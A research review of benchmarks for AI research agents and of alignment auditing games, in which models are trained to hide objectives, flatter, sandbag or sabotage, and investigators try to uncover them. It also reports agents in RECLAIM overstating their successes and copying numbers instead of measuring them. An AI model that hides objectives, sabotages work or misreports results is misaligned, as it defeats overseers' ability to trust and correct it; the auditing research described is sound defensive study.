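Suppose an agent makes five claims, and the three that are right cover three of the paper's six findings. Its precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and its recall is 3/6 = 0.50, so its F1 is about 0.55. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so an agent can't get a high score by making dozens of guesses or by making only one safe claim.

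Wang and colleagues compared the automatic scoring with human work on a third of the cases they sampled from, and report a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. But this check covers only how conclusions are split into claims, not whether the language model correctly judges which claims match the paper.

The annotators may also have been lenient when checking for matches. For the run described above, a human annotator listed three claims: early positions are best, middle positions are worst, and accuracy recovers slightly at the end. The recovery makes the curve U-shaped, but the language model replaced that claim with advice to put important content first, and the annotators accepted this as a match.

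### Results on the 30 core tasks

The researchers tested Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, with two different models. They ran most of the experiments in August 2025. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the table gives average scores out of 100.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on *Lost in the Middle* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
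| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 60.1 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 | 91.7 |
| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 71.1 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 | 57.0 |

Even the best agent averaged below 50. FIRE-Bench has no human comparison group, so it is hard to say how this compares with people. The original researchers would score 100 by definition, but others with the same question might run different experiments or emphasise different results. The agents also spent little time and money, with most runs taking less than an hour and the average task costing under a dollar.

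Scores varied between attempts at the same task. On a task about whether models can tell when they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. A researcher who ran the agent only once could not tell whether that run had succeeded or failed.

The agents did best when the question largely determined the experiment, as in *Lost in the Middle*. They did much worse when the experiment needed a careful control. One task asked whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some racial groups. The original researchers removed every racial indicator from the patients' notes, then added back a single label, so only the label could explain a change in the prediction. Two of the four agents scored zero on this task in all three attempts, and none averaged above 34.2.

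Wang and colleagues write that every agent failed to use this control, but one run in their appendix seems to contradict them. The agent reported that it had removed all racial cues from the notes of 100 patients, compared five labels and found no significant differences. However, only 182 of the 500 responses were usable. If its report is accurate, the agent designed a good control and then lost most of its statistical power, which is a different failure from the one the researchers describe.

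The researchers also used a language model to trace each error to one of four stages: planning, implementation, running the experiment, or drawing conclusions. They then reviewed its decisions. Most errors came from planning or drawing conclusions, but the planning category is broad. It includes using a different method from the one in the original paper, even a reasonable one.

A run on whether models can correct their own reasoning shows how a conclusion can go wrong. The agent reported that two rounds of self-correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics from 63% to 97%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, had scored 83% on its first attempt, so GPT-4o's low starting score was probably due to the way the agent formatted or read its answers. If so, the later rounds may mainly have repaired the format. The agent could also test only 30 questions per dataset, because the task allowed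 300 calls to each model. With so few questions, chance typically moves an accuracy of 70% by about eight points.

### Remembering the paper

An agent might score well because the paper was in its model's training data. The researchers compared papers from before and after the training cut-off of each OpenHands model, grouping the tasks by difficulty, and found no consistent advantage for older papers. But the groups were very small. With GPT-5, the agent averaged 44.5 on seven medium-difficulty tasks from older papers and 23.1 on six from newer ones, while on hard tasks it did better on the newer papers. They also left out Claude Code and Codex, the two highest-scoring agents.

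Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that remembers a paper still has to write working code and draw conclusions from its output, but the score they use depends only on the conclusions. An agent that remembered the U-shaped curve could report it after a poor experiment and get full marks. The researchers also did not block the original papers on the web, although they found no sign in the logs that agents had looked them up.

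### Grokking and neural collapse

Five of the ten extra tasks are about vision, and five are about how neural networks learn. Two of the network tasks concern well-known puzzles of training, grokking and neural collapse. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early and much later suddenly begins to get new examples right. In neural collapse, which happens late in the training of a classifier, the network's internal representations of all the examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The grokking task comes from a study that used partly corrupted data, and the neural-collapse task comes from a comparison of different loss functions. These tasks have published answers, unlike the open questions about grokking that agents have written their own papers on.

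The researchers left out Claude Code to save money. The other agents had these average F1 scores, with the group averages calculated from the scores for each task:

| Task | OpenHands (o4-mini) | OpenHands (GPT-5) | Codex (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking | 7.7 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Neural collapse | 33.3 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| All five network tasks | 31.9 | 14.2 | 40.8 |
| All five vision tasks | 14.9 | 12.4 | 19.7 |

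No agent reliably recovered the findings on grokking or neural collapse. OpenHands with o4-mini averaged 33.3, with a standard deviation of 47.1, which matches one perfect run and two zeros. OpenHands with GPT-5 went over the one-hour limit on three of the five network tasks, which probably explains its three zeros. Codex used the same model and finished in time, so the zeros may be due more to the scaffold than to the model's understanding of training.

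Wang and colleagues say all three agents averaged below 25 on the ten tasks, but Codex's scores average 30.2. The vision tasks pull the averages down. Codex and OpenHands with o4-mini did about as well on the network tasks as on the core tasks, though much of this comes from one task, which tested whether different networks learn examples in the same order and on which Codex scored 87.4.

These results also don't measure how well the agents explained anything, because F1 gives every claim the same weight. A correct description of when a network starts to generalise can raise the score as much as a correct claim about why it does.

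### Valid answers that the authors did not give

FIRE-Bench counts an agent's conclusion as an error if it isn't in the original paper, even if the conclusion is sound. To see how often this happened, the paper sorts the claims marked incorrect into types. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were plausible alternatives to the published finding. Between 76% and 95%, depending on the agent, either contradicted the finding or did not address the question.

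This suggests that the scoring rarely punished good answers. But the published paper was also the standard for what counted as a contradiction, so if its finding is wrong, or no longer holds for the version of the model that the agent tested, a correct claim that disagrees with the paper will count as a contradiction.

The problem would be much worse for disputed explanations. An agent that explained emergent misalignment by a persona would pass a rediscovery test built on OpenAI's study of persona features but fail one built on *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Researchers can avoid this only if they know the cause independently, for example because they planted it in the training data.

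### Reproducing reported results

Coding seemed not to be a serious obstacle for agents in FIRE-Bench, but most of its experiments only involve prompting a model. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 machine learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, the agent received the full text, any code, data and models the authors had released, and one result to reproduce. The agent therefore had little to discover, and its main task was to get the experiment to run properly.

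The highest reproduction rate any agent achieved was 41% when the authors had released everything, 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when there was no code. For a rough human comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues mention a 2019 replication effort that succeeded with 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, but those were different papers, and nobody has tried to reproduce these 100 by hand. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent followed the method but got a number outside the accepted range. Without a human attempt, it is impossible to tell whether the agent made a mistake, the result varies by chance, or the paper is wrong.

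The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7, and each ran once per paper. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger systems may well do better.

Unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so lack of computing power does not explain the failures. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. When successful agents had to rebuild a method, they made this check before starting compute-intensive runs.

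The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They reported 128 successes, but a separate language model that audited the logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27. In nine runs, the main failure was that the agent reported a number from the released files instead of measuring it. Human graders mostly agreed with the auditor about which runs had succeeded (F1 of 0.82).

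### From accurate predictions to insights

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 26 research problems from six sciences. In each, the agent starts from a puzzling observation, runs experiments, and submits a written mechanism and a program that makes predictions from it. One score is based on the program's predictions. For a second score, two language models judge whether the mechanism can answer a list of questions about the phenomenon, such as why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. Experts in each field helped write the questions.

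Only three of the problems concern machine learning, but two of them are close to this report's subject. One is about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. The other is about changes in a model's stated beliefs. For both, the agent can test a training explanation directly by removing selected examples from the training data and fine-tuning a model again.

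| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions answered | Problems on which the mechanism broke a basic scientific assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Existing human research | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

These scores cover all six sciences. Geng and colleagues found that agents did relatively poorly on both measures in computer science, but that field had only three problems, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

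The best agents nearly matched existing research in predictive accuracy within four hours per problem. They were far behind on insights. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because some insight questions are drawn from the same research that serves as the human reference. As in FIRE-Bench, an agent gets no credit for a valid insight that isn't on the list.

Comparing the agents avoids this difficulty. Fable 5.1 and Astra predicted equally well, but Fable's mechanisms answered many more of the questions. When two agents differed on both measures for the same problem, the one with better predictions had the lower insight score about 40% of the time.

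The main insight score also includes work by the judges, who could run new experiments to find out what followed from a mechanism. Counting only insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested lowered Fable 5.1's score from 42.4% to 22.7%. This stricter score better reflects what a training explanation requires. Even so, the experts thought some of the automatic judgements were too generous.

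Experts in neuroscience and plasma physics read the logs of Fable 5.1 and Astra and found that agents often treated a good fit as an explanation. In a problem about how worms search for food, one agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the result as the mechanism. In a problem about fusion reactors, Fable 5.1 noticed that one of its results might be a numerical artefact, but did not run the simple test that would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

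But the agents also designed some good controls, which the FIRE-Bench agents had struggled to do. In a problem about how the brain predicts language, Astra used a model that simulates brain responses to sound. Astra made two recordings that differed only after the first 25 seconds. The simulated responses already differed in the first ten seconds, so the simulator must have been using later sounds to calculate earlier responses. Astra concluded that this early difference came from the simulator and was not evidence that the brain anticipates sounds.

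## Tracing a behaviour to a cause planted in training

To create a test with a known cause, researchers train a behaviour or objective into a model, then ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. They call this an auditing game.

An investigator can succeed in such a game to different degrees. They might name the behaviour, for example that a model gives only positive feedback to people from one company, but this doesn't explain how training produced it. They might go further and name the training data responsible. It is harder still to explain why the data changed the model's behaviour in situations the data did not cover, as the rival accounts of emergent misalignment try to do.

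### The 2025 auditing game

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a version of Claude that they had secretly trained to please reward models. A reward model scores answers during post-training as a substitute for human judgement. The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as preferring recipes with chocolate or variable names in a style that Python programmers normally avoid. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that this version of Claude took several months to build (*Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*).

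The training had three stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents that described the 52 biases as real research findings.
2. Further training, first on examples and then with rewards, taught it to exploit most of the biases. The researchers held back five.
3. Training against hostile questioning taught it not to reveal the objective.

The five held-back biases matter because the model had read about them but was never rewarded for exploiting them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three stages with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method. This model also exploited the held-back biases, and did so more often after the second stage than before it. A list of odd habits would therefore have been an incomplete answer, and the investigators needed to find the general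 objective behind them.

Four teams of researchers investigated the original model. Three had its parameters and samples of its training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. Because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data, the result does not show which made the difference. Marks said such audits take teams a few days, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours.

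Some of the evidence came from a gap in the third stage of training, which had covered only the assistant's replies. When researchers made the model write the user's next message instead, it openly described the objective in 1.2% of samples. In another test, they gave the model an unfinished sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely, and 11.4% of the completions revealed something about the biases. Researchers also found internal features that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even in answers to harmless questions.

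Auditors cannot rely on such gaps. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, both prompting methods worked before the third stage but almost never after it.

### Auditing agents on the same model

Researchers had already tested AI agents on problems with known answers. In FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, agents experimented with functions and described what the functions did. The benchmark tested descriptions of behaviour rather than explanations of training, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

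In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported how an AI agent did on the game the human teams had played. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools, which show activity inside the network. In one run, these tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed.

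But a single agent found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. This is a serious weakness when one objective produces dozens of unrelated habits, because an agent that has found one habit can spend the rest of its run confirming it. Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

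Pooling helps because different agents start with different hypotheses. If each investigation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent investigations succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.13, this is 43% for four investigations and 75% for ten. In practice the gain will usually be smaller, because copies of one agent share blind spots, and whoever combines the findings must pick the right one out of many wrong ones.

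All three human teams with comparable access succeeded, so they did better than the agents. But three teams are too few to estimate a human success rate, and the agents did not have the same time or working conditions. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so their results may be better than they would be on a new model. But the agents sometimes lost track of what they had done during long investigations, a weakness newer systems may have partly overcome.

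At these success rates, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has an objective like this one, and the agents never raise a false alarm. That probability falls to 47% if one agent finds nothing, and to 37% if the pooled investigation finds nothing.

### AuditBench

Testing investigators on one model gives limited evidence of their ability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more cheerful, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in specific situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety.

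The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by giving them examples of evasive answers or by also penalising admissions. Using every combination of these methods for 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

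The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and a language model counted the attempt as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the 13 set-ups.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
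| Assisted text completion | A second model writes many fragments of text for the audited model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The audited model writes the user's messages in many different conversations | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The audited model must begin its replies with words chosen by a second model | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of 50 probing conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
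| Honesty steering | The tool adds an internal direction associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The first three tools improved the investigator's success rate only with the second model's help. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, it succeeded between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time, no better than with ordinary chat. It did not use text completion at all in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

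The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents and then on examples of evasive answers. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models trained on conversations and penalised for admissions, and on these no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Interpretability tools helped somewhat on the easiest models but, on average, slightly lowered success on those trained with penalties.

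In one of the clearer successes, the investigator examined a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. It rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then asked for feedback while posing as staff of different laboratories, and the favouritism became obvious. When the experimenters had hidden the behaviour with examples of evasive answers, the investigator found it with this tool in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how they had planted it.

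The investigator often missed the right answer even when it had useful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected outputs, the interpretability tool showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator took it for flattery. The summaries also narrowed its search. With them, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and half of those attempts pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Like the agents in the earlier game, it gave too much weight to its first leads.

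No people attempted AuditBench, so it has no human baseline. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the scaffold to matter less as agents improve. In April 2026 Anthropic reported another approach, introspection adapters, which trains a model to report the behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. If it works reliably, it could supply the hypotheses that AuditBench's investigator failed to generate.

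### False alarms and innocent models

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often the investigator would wrongly report a planted behaviour in a normal model. Two games that included normal models had very different results.

In the first, a human team looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The team had to say which of five models were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two were sandbagging and three were decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the team classified only one of the five correctly.

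The second game tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. In *Pre-deployment Auditing Can Catch an Overt Saboteur* (2026), Anthropic asked one person, working with an auditing agent, to examine three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two normal ones. The sabotaging models deleted data, broke code or gave unhelpful answers, mostly when used inside Anthropic. The auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the normal ones. But nobody had trained the models to hide the sabotage, so the game tested only whether the audit worked in easy cases.

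### From a strange joke to the training data

An investigator who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) let an agent running on GPT-5 do this. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tuned models, including 20 that had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six with emergent misalignment, and six trained to hide a secret word.

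One of the models with emergent misalignment had trained on risky financial advice. The investigation went as follows:

1. A program ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through the original model and the fine-tuned one. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), it calculated the average difference in activity in a middle layer of the network.
2. A second tool translated this difference into words. The list included "stocks", "options", "investments" and "high", although the web text had nothing to do with finance.
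3. The program then added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered unrelated requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and buying high-growth stocks.
4. The agent received these results, formed hypotheses and tested them by sending prompts to both models.
5. It concluded that the training data had promoted speculative investing and high-risk strategies. It also noted that the model recommended extreme risks on subjects other than finance.

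A language model given the true cause gave this answer the top score of 5. The agent had correctly inferred the kind of data responsible without seeing any of it. It had also found that the effect went beyond finance, but it did not explain why. Its answer is compatible with both the persona and the efficiency explanations of emergent misalignment.

Across the study, agents with these tools did more than twice as well as chat-only agents at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. The second ratio is large mainly because chat-only agents got almost no details right.

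Kocher and colleagues use a simpler comparison that does not require access to a model's internal activity. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For each token v after a piece of text x, their method calculates:

Δ(v, x) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

It then lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position in a large collection of ordinary text, and counts how often each token appears on these lists. A model trained on documents about baking may raise the score of "cake" even in a text about something else. This rise can be too small to affect what the model writes, so an investigator who only chats with the model would miss it.

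This method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method did, and a GPT-5 agent given the tokens identified the training subject more accurately. On models with many planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. These tokens would give an auditor useful leads, but someone would still have to work out what the biases have in common.

In one test, Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tended to rise together. The model had learned false facts about baking and about comments in Python code, and the method produced a separate group for each. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The headings had left a trace in the model, but it was unrelated to the planted facts. An agent that treats every trace of the training data as a cause of the behaviour would make mistakes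 in such cases.

### Which answers the studies scored

| Study | The behaviour | The training data responsible | Why the effect spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 game, with human teams and with agents | Scored, as one objective behind many habits | Available as evidence, but not scored separately | Not scored |
| AuditBench | Scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Minder and colleagues | Scored as part of the purpose of the training | Scored as a general description | Not scored |
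| Kocher and colleagues | Not scored separately | Scored as a subject | Not scored |

Even the studies that scored answers about the training data accepted a description of what the data was about. No agent had to identify the individual examples responsible, remove them and retrain the model to check. Researchers could score a description without this check because they already knew the cause, but a developer facing an unexplained behaviour would need it. EurekaBench allows agents to run this check in two problems, but does not require them to identify the responsible examples.

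In these studies, human researchers came closest to explaining why an effect spread, using a model they had built. Sheshadri and colleagues compared two versions of the second training stage in their replication. The model also began to exploit the held-back biases when they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when they trained it on the better answers alone. The first stage was the same in both versions, so the spread depended on the training method as well as on the documents.

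They also found an internal feature that was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or by adding needless decimal places. The same feature was active on the documents that described the biases. This suggests that the model's internal representations link the behaviour to those descriptions. But the researchers did not switch the feature off, so they don't know whether the behaviour depends on it.

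This last kind of explanation would be difficult to turn into a benchmark. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, favours measuring progress in auditing by scores that researchers can try to raise. Richard Ngo objected in a comment that great science often introduces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. His objection is weak when the task is to find a planted behaviour, since an investigator either finds it or doesn't. It is stronger for emergent misalignment, where researchers disagree about whether "persona" is even the right concept.

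### Whether planted causes are too easy to find

A planted cause is usually simpler and more distinctive than whatever shapes a model in ordinary training, a criticism Minder and colleagues make of their own test models. When every training example is about baking, the model can learn a constant tendency towards baking that has little to do with the particular facts. To test this, they removed the constant difference that fine-tuning had made to the models' internal activity, which their agent had been relying on. The models then did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as one would expect if the difference came from overfitting to a single subject.

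AuditBench has a similar weakness. Assisted text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, probably because continuing plain text resembles their training. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations.

One remedy is to mix unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues found that this mostly removed the telltale difference, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. Kocher and colleagues' method still worked on such mixtures, including one in which a third of the data was planted and the rest was ordinary text. A mixture with only a few hundred bad examples among millions would be a much harder and more realistic test.

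Planted cases are also harder than ordinary ones in one respect, because researchers often train the model to hide the behaviour. A model that flatters users because of ordinary post-training usually hasn't been trained to hide it, and people can notice the flattery by talking to the model. The objective in the 2025 game was also plausible, since real models exploit errors in reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues point to flattery as one result.

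Given these replies, it is reasonable to use planted cases to compare tools and identify weak investigators. An agent that cannot find a single planted cause will probably do poorly when a behaviour has many small causes spread over several stages of training. Success is harder to interpret, because AuditBench's results changed so much with the training method that a high score on one kind of model is weak evidence of success on another. Nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

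Agents have also found unplanted behaviours. Anthropic credits one of its 2025 agents with discovering that Claude 4 models tend to drift into a state it calls "spiritual bliss", but this discovery doesn't explain what causes the behaviour. Laboratories' searches for the causes of real incidents are more relevant evidence, although there is no known answer to check their conclusions against. *Data Centric Interpretability for LLM Based Multi Agent* also lacks a known answer. It uses automated methods to propose hypotheses about how models changed while learning the strategy game Diplomacy by reinforcement learning. The methods detected role-playing, switches between languages and bugs in the game environment, and the researchers checked some of the findings with automated tests and two studies of human users. The hypotheses describe what changed during training, but a separate experiment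 would be needed to show what caused each change.

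## Agents and researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

In an auditing game, an investigator is scored on what they say about a model's training. An experiment can also let the investigator change the training and score the resulting model. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind comparing AI agents with human researchers on the same training problem. The agents scored far higher. Several of their methods rest on ideas about why training works, which raises the question of whether the experiment tested those ideas or only measured how well the methods performed.

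### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers can train today's models on human judgements because people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one. This may stop working once models are more capable than the people judging them. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem, in which a small model stands in for the human and a larger one for the more capable system. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the set-up, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its three steps:

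1. Researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. The teacher labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune the large model on those labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

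PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 64.6%. The PGR is then 4.6/20 = 0.23. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

Burns and colleagues argued that people need to understand when and why weak-to-strong methods work before they can trust them in high-stakes settings. One concern was that the strong student might learn to imitate its weak teacher's mistakes. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well a method worked but doesn't show why it worked.

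### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. They built three datasets of questions with two possible answers. In the first, the model chooses the better of two chat replies. In the other two, it decides whether a solution to a mathematics or programming problem is correct. Each dataset had one test set similar to the training data and another from different sources or with harder problems.

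The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this as often as they liked. They worked only on the chat dataset, and the researchers kept the other two for later tests.

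| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Two of the study's authors | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Seven days | Five further days, 800 agent-hours in total |
| Task | Tune four published methods | Invent, combine and tune methods |
| Best PGR on the chat dataset | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, while the agents could try anything. The agents also started with working code for the researchers' methods. If both researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' time. The experiment shows that the agents did better than a week of competent tuning, but it doesn't show how they would compare with researchers who had 800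 hours to invent their own methods.

The unlimited scoring also favoured the agents. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it made their test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. In the example above, if the test had 1,000 questions, chance would typically move the student's accuracy by about 1.5 points, and so its PGR by about 0.08. If an agent submitted 500 equally good models, the luckiest might score about 0.23 above its true PGR. That distortion is serious, but much smaller than the agents' lead of 0.74.

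### What the agents discovered

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolutionary search | Looks inside the student for a direction that separates true from false, favours labels that agree with it, then improves the student by trying small random changes | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong, then corrects its labels using the student's own opinion before training | 0.78 |
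| Overlap Density | Trains on the half of the data whose labels best fit the student's internal representations | 0.75 |
| MDL Curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is confident about, then on everything | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trusts a label less if the student's loss on that example barely fell during a trial run | 0.62 |

Two of these have names taken from recent papers by human researchers. The agents are unlikely to have come up with both terms independently. They might have got them from memory, a search or the people who set up the experiment.

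#### Overlap Density

The method works as follows:

1. The student, before any fine-tuning, turns each example into a list of numbers called an embedding. Examples that the student represents similarly get similar embeddings.
2. The method gives each example four scores. They measure how well a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding, how many of the nearest examples have the same label, how many examples lie nearby, and whether the teacher was moderately confident. The ideal confidence is about 89%, because the agent assumed that more confident labels might reflect a shortcut and less confident ones might be noise.
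3. It combines the scores and keeps the top half of the examples, with equal numbers of each answer.
4. It fine-tunes the student on that half, using the teacher's labels unchanged.

The hypothesis behind this method is that a student learns best from weak labels that fit its way of representing the data. A simpler explanation is that such labels are more often correct, so the method just removes mistakes.

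The term "overlap density" appears in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024), although Wen and colleagues call the idea "alien". It means the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the stronger model can use. The weaker model, acting as teacher, labels these examples correctly by using the easy pattern. The stronger model, acting as student, can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to examples where the easy pattern is missing.

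The agent's version does not measure this. Shin and colleagues find overlapping examples by first picking out those on which the teacher is unsure, which probably contain only the hard pattern, and then looking for confidently labelled examples that resemble them. The agent's four scores include no such comparison, so they could be high for examples with only an easy pattern, as long as the labels are consistent.

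Shin and colleagues tested their hypothesis by varying the supposed cause, the share of overlapping examples in the students' training data, from 0% to 100%. Across 19 datasets, accuracy generally rose with that share. However, mixtures with more overlapping examples probably also had fewer wrong labels, because the search for overlap excludes examples on which the teacher is unsure. Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing because they controlled the patterns directly, and most of the improvement was on test examples that contained only the hard pattern, as the hypothesis predicts.

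The agents' score of 0.75 does not provide comparable evidence. Wen and colleagues have the correct labels, so they could test the agent's hypothesis by selecting two sets of examples with equally accurate labels, one that fits the student's representations well and one that fits them badly. If the first set still produced a better student, that would support the agent's hypothesis over the simpler explanation.

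#### Epiplexity

The second method uses the training process itself as evidence about the data:

1. It splits the data in two, trains a copy of the student on each half, and has each copy label the half it has not seen. This gives every example a new label in the form of a probability.
2. It fine-tunes another copy on the new labels and records the loss on each example the first and last time the model sees it.
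3. It subtracts the last loss from the first. A large fall is supposed to mean that the example contains something learnable, and a fall near zero that it is noise.
4. It keeps the new labels for the 60% of examples with the largest falls. For the rest it moves the label towards 50%, most strongly where the loss fell least. A label of 90% that moves halfway becomes 70%.
5. It trains the final student on all the examples.

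The hypothesis is that a model's loss falls on examples with real structure but not on noise. It has two obvious problems. If the student gives the right answer a probability of 95% at the start and 97% at the end, the loss falls only from 0.05 to 0.03, so the method treats an easy, correctly labelled example as noise. The student might also give a wrong label a probability of 10% at first and 90% after memorising it. The loss then falls from 2.3 to 0.1, so the method treats the mistake as highly learnable.

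Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, introduced the term "epiplexity" for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Their quick estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final value, measured over a whole dataset. The agent reduced this to the difference between two points on the loss curve of a single example. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity does not depend on whether the structure is useful for a particular task, so even a correct measurement would not show that a label was right.

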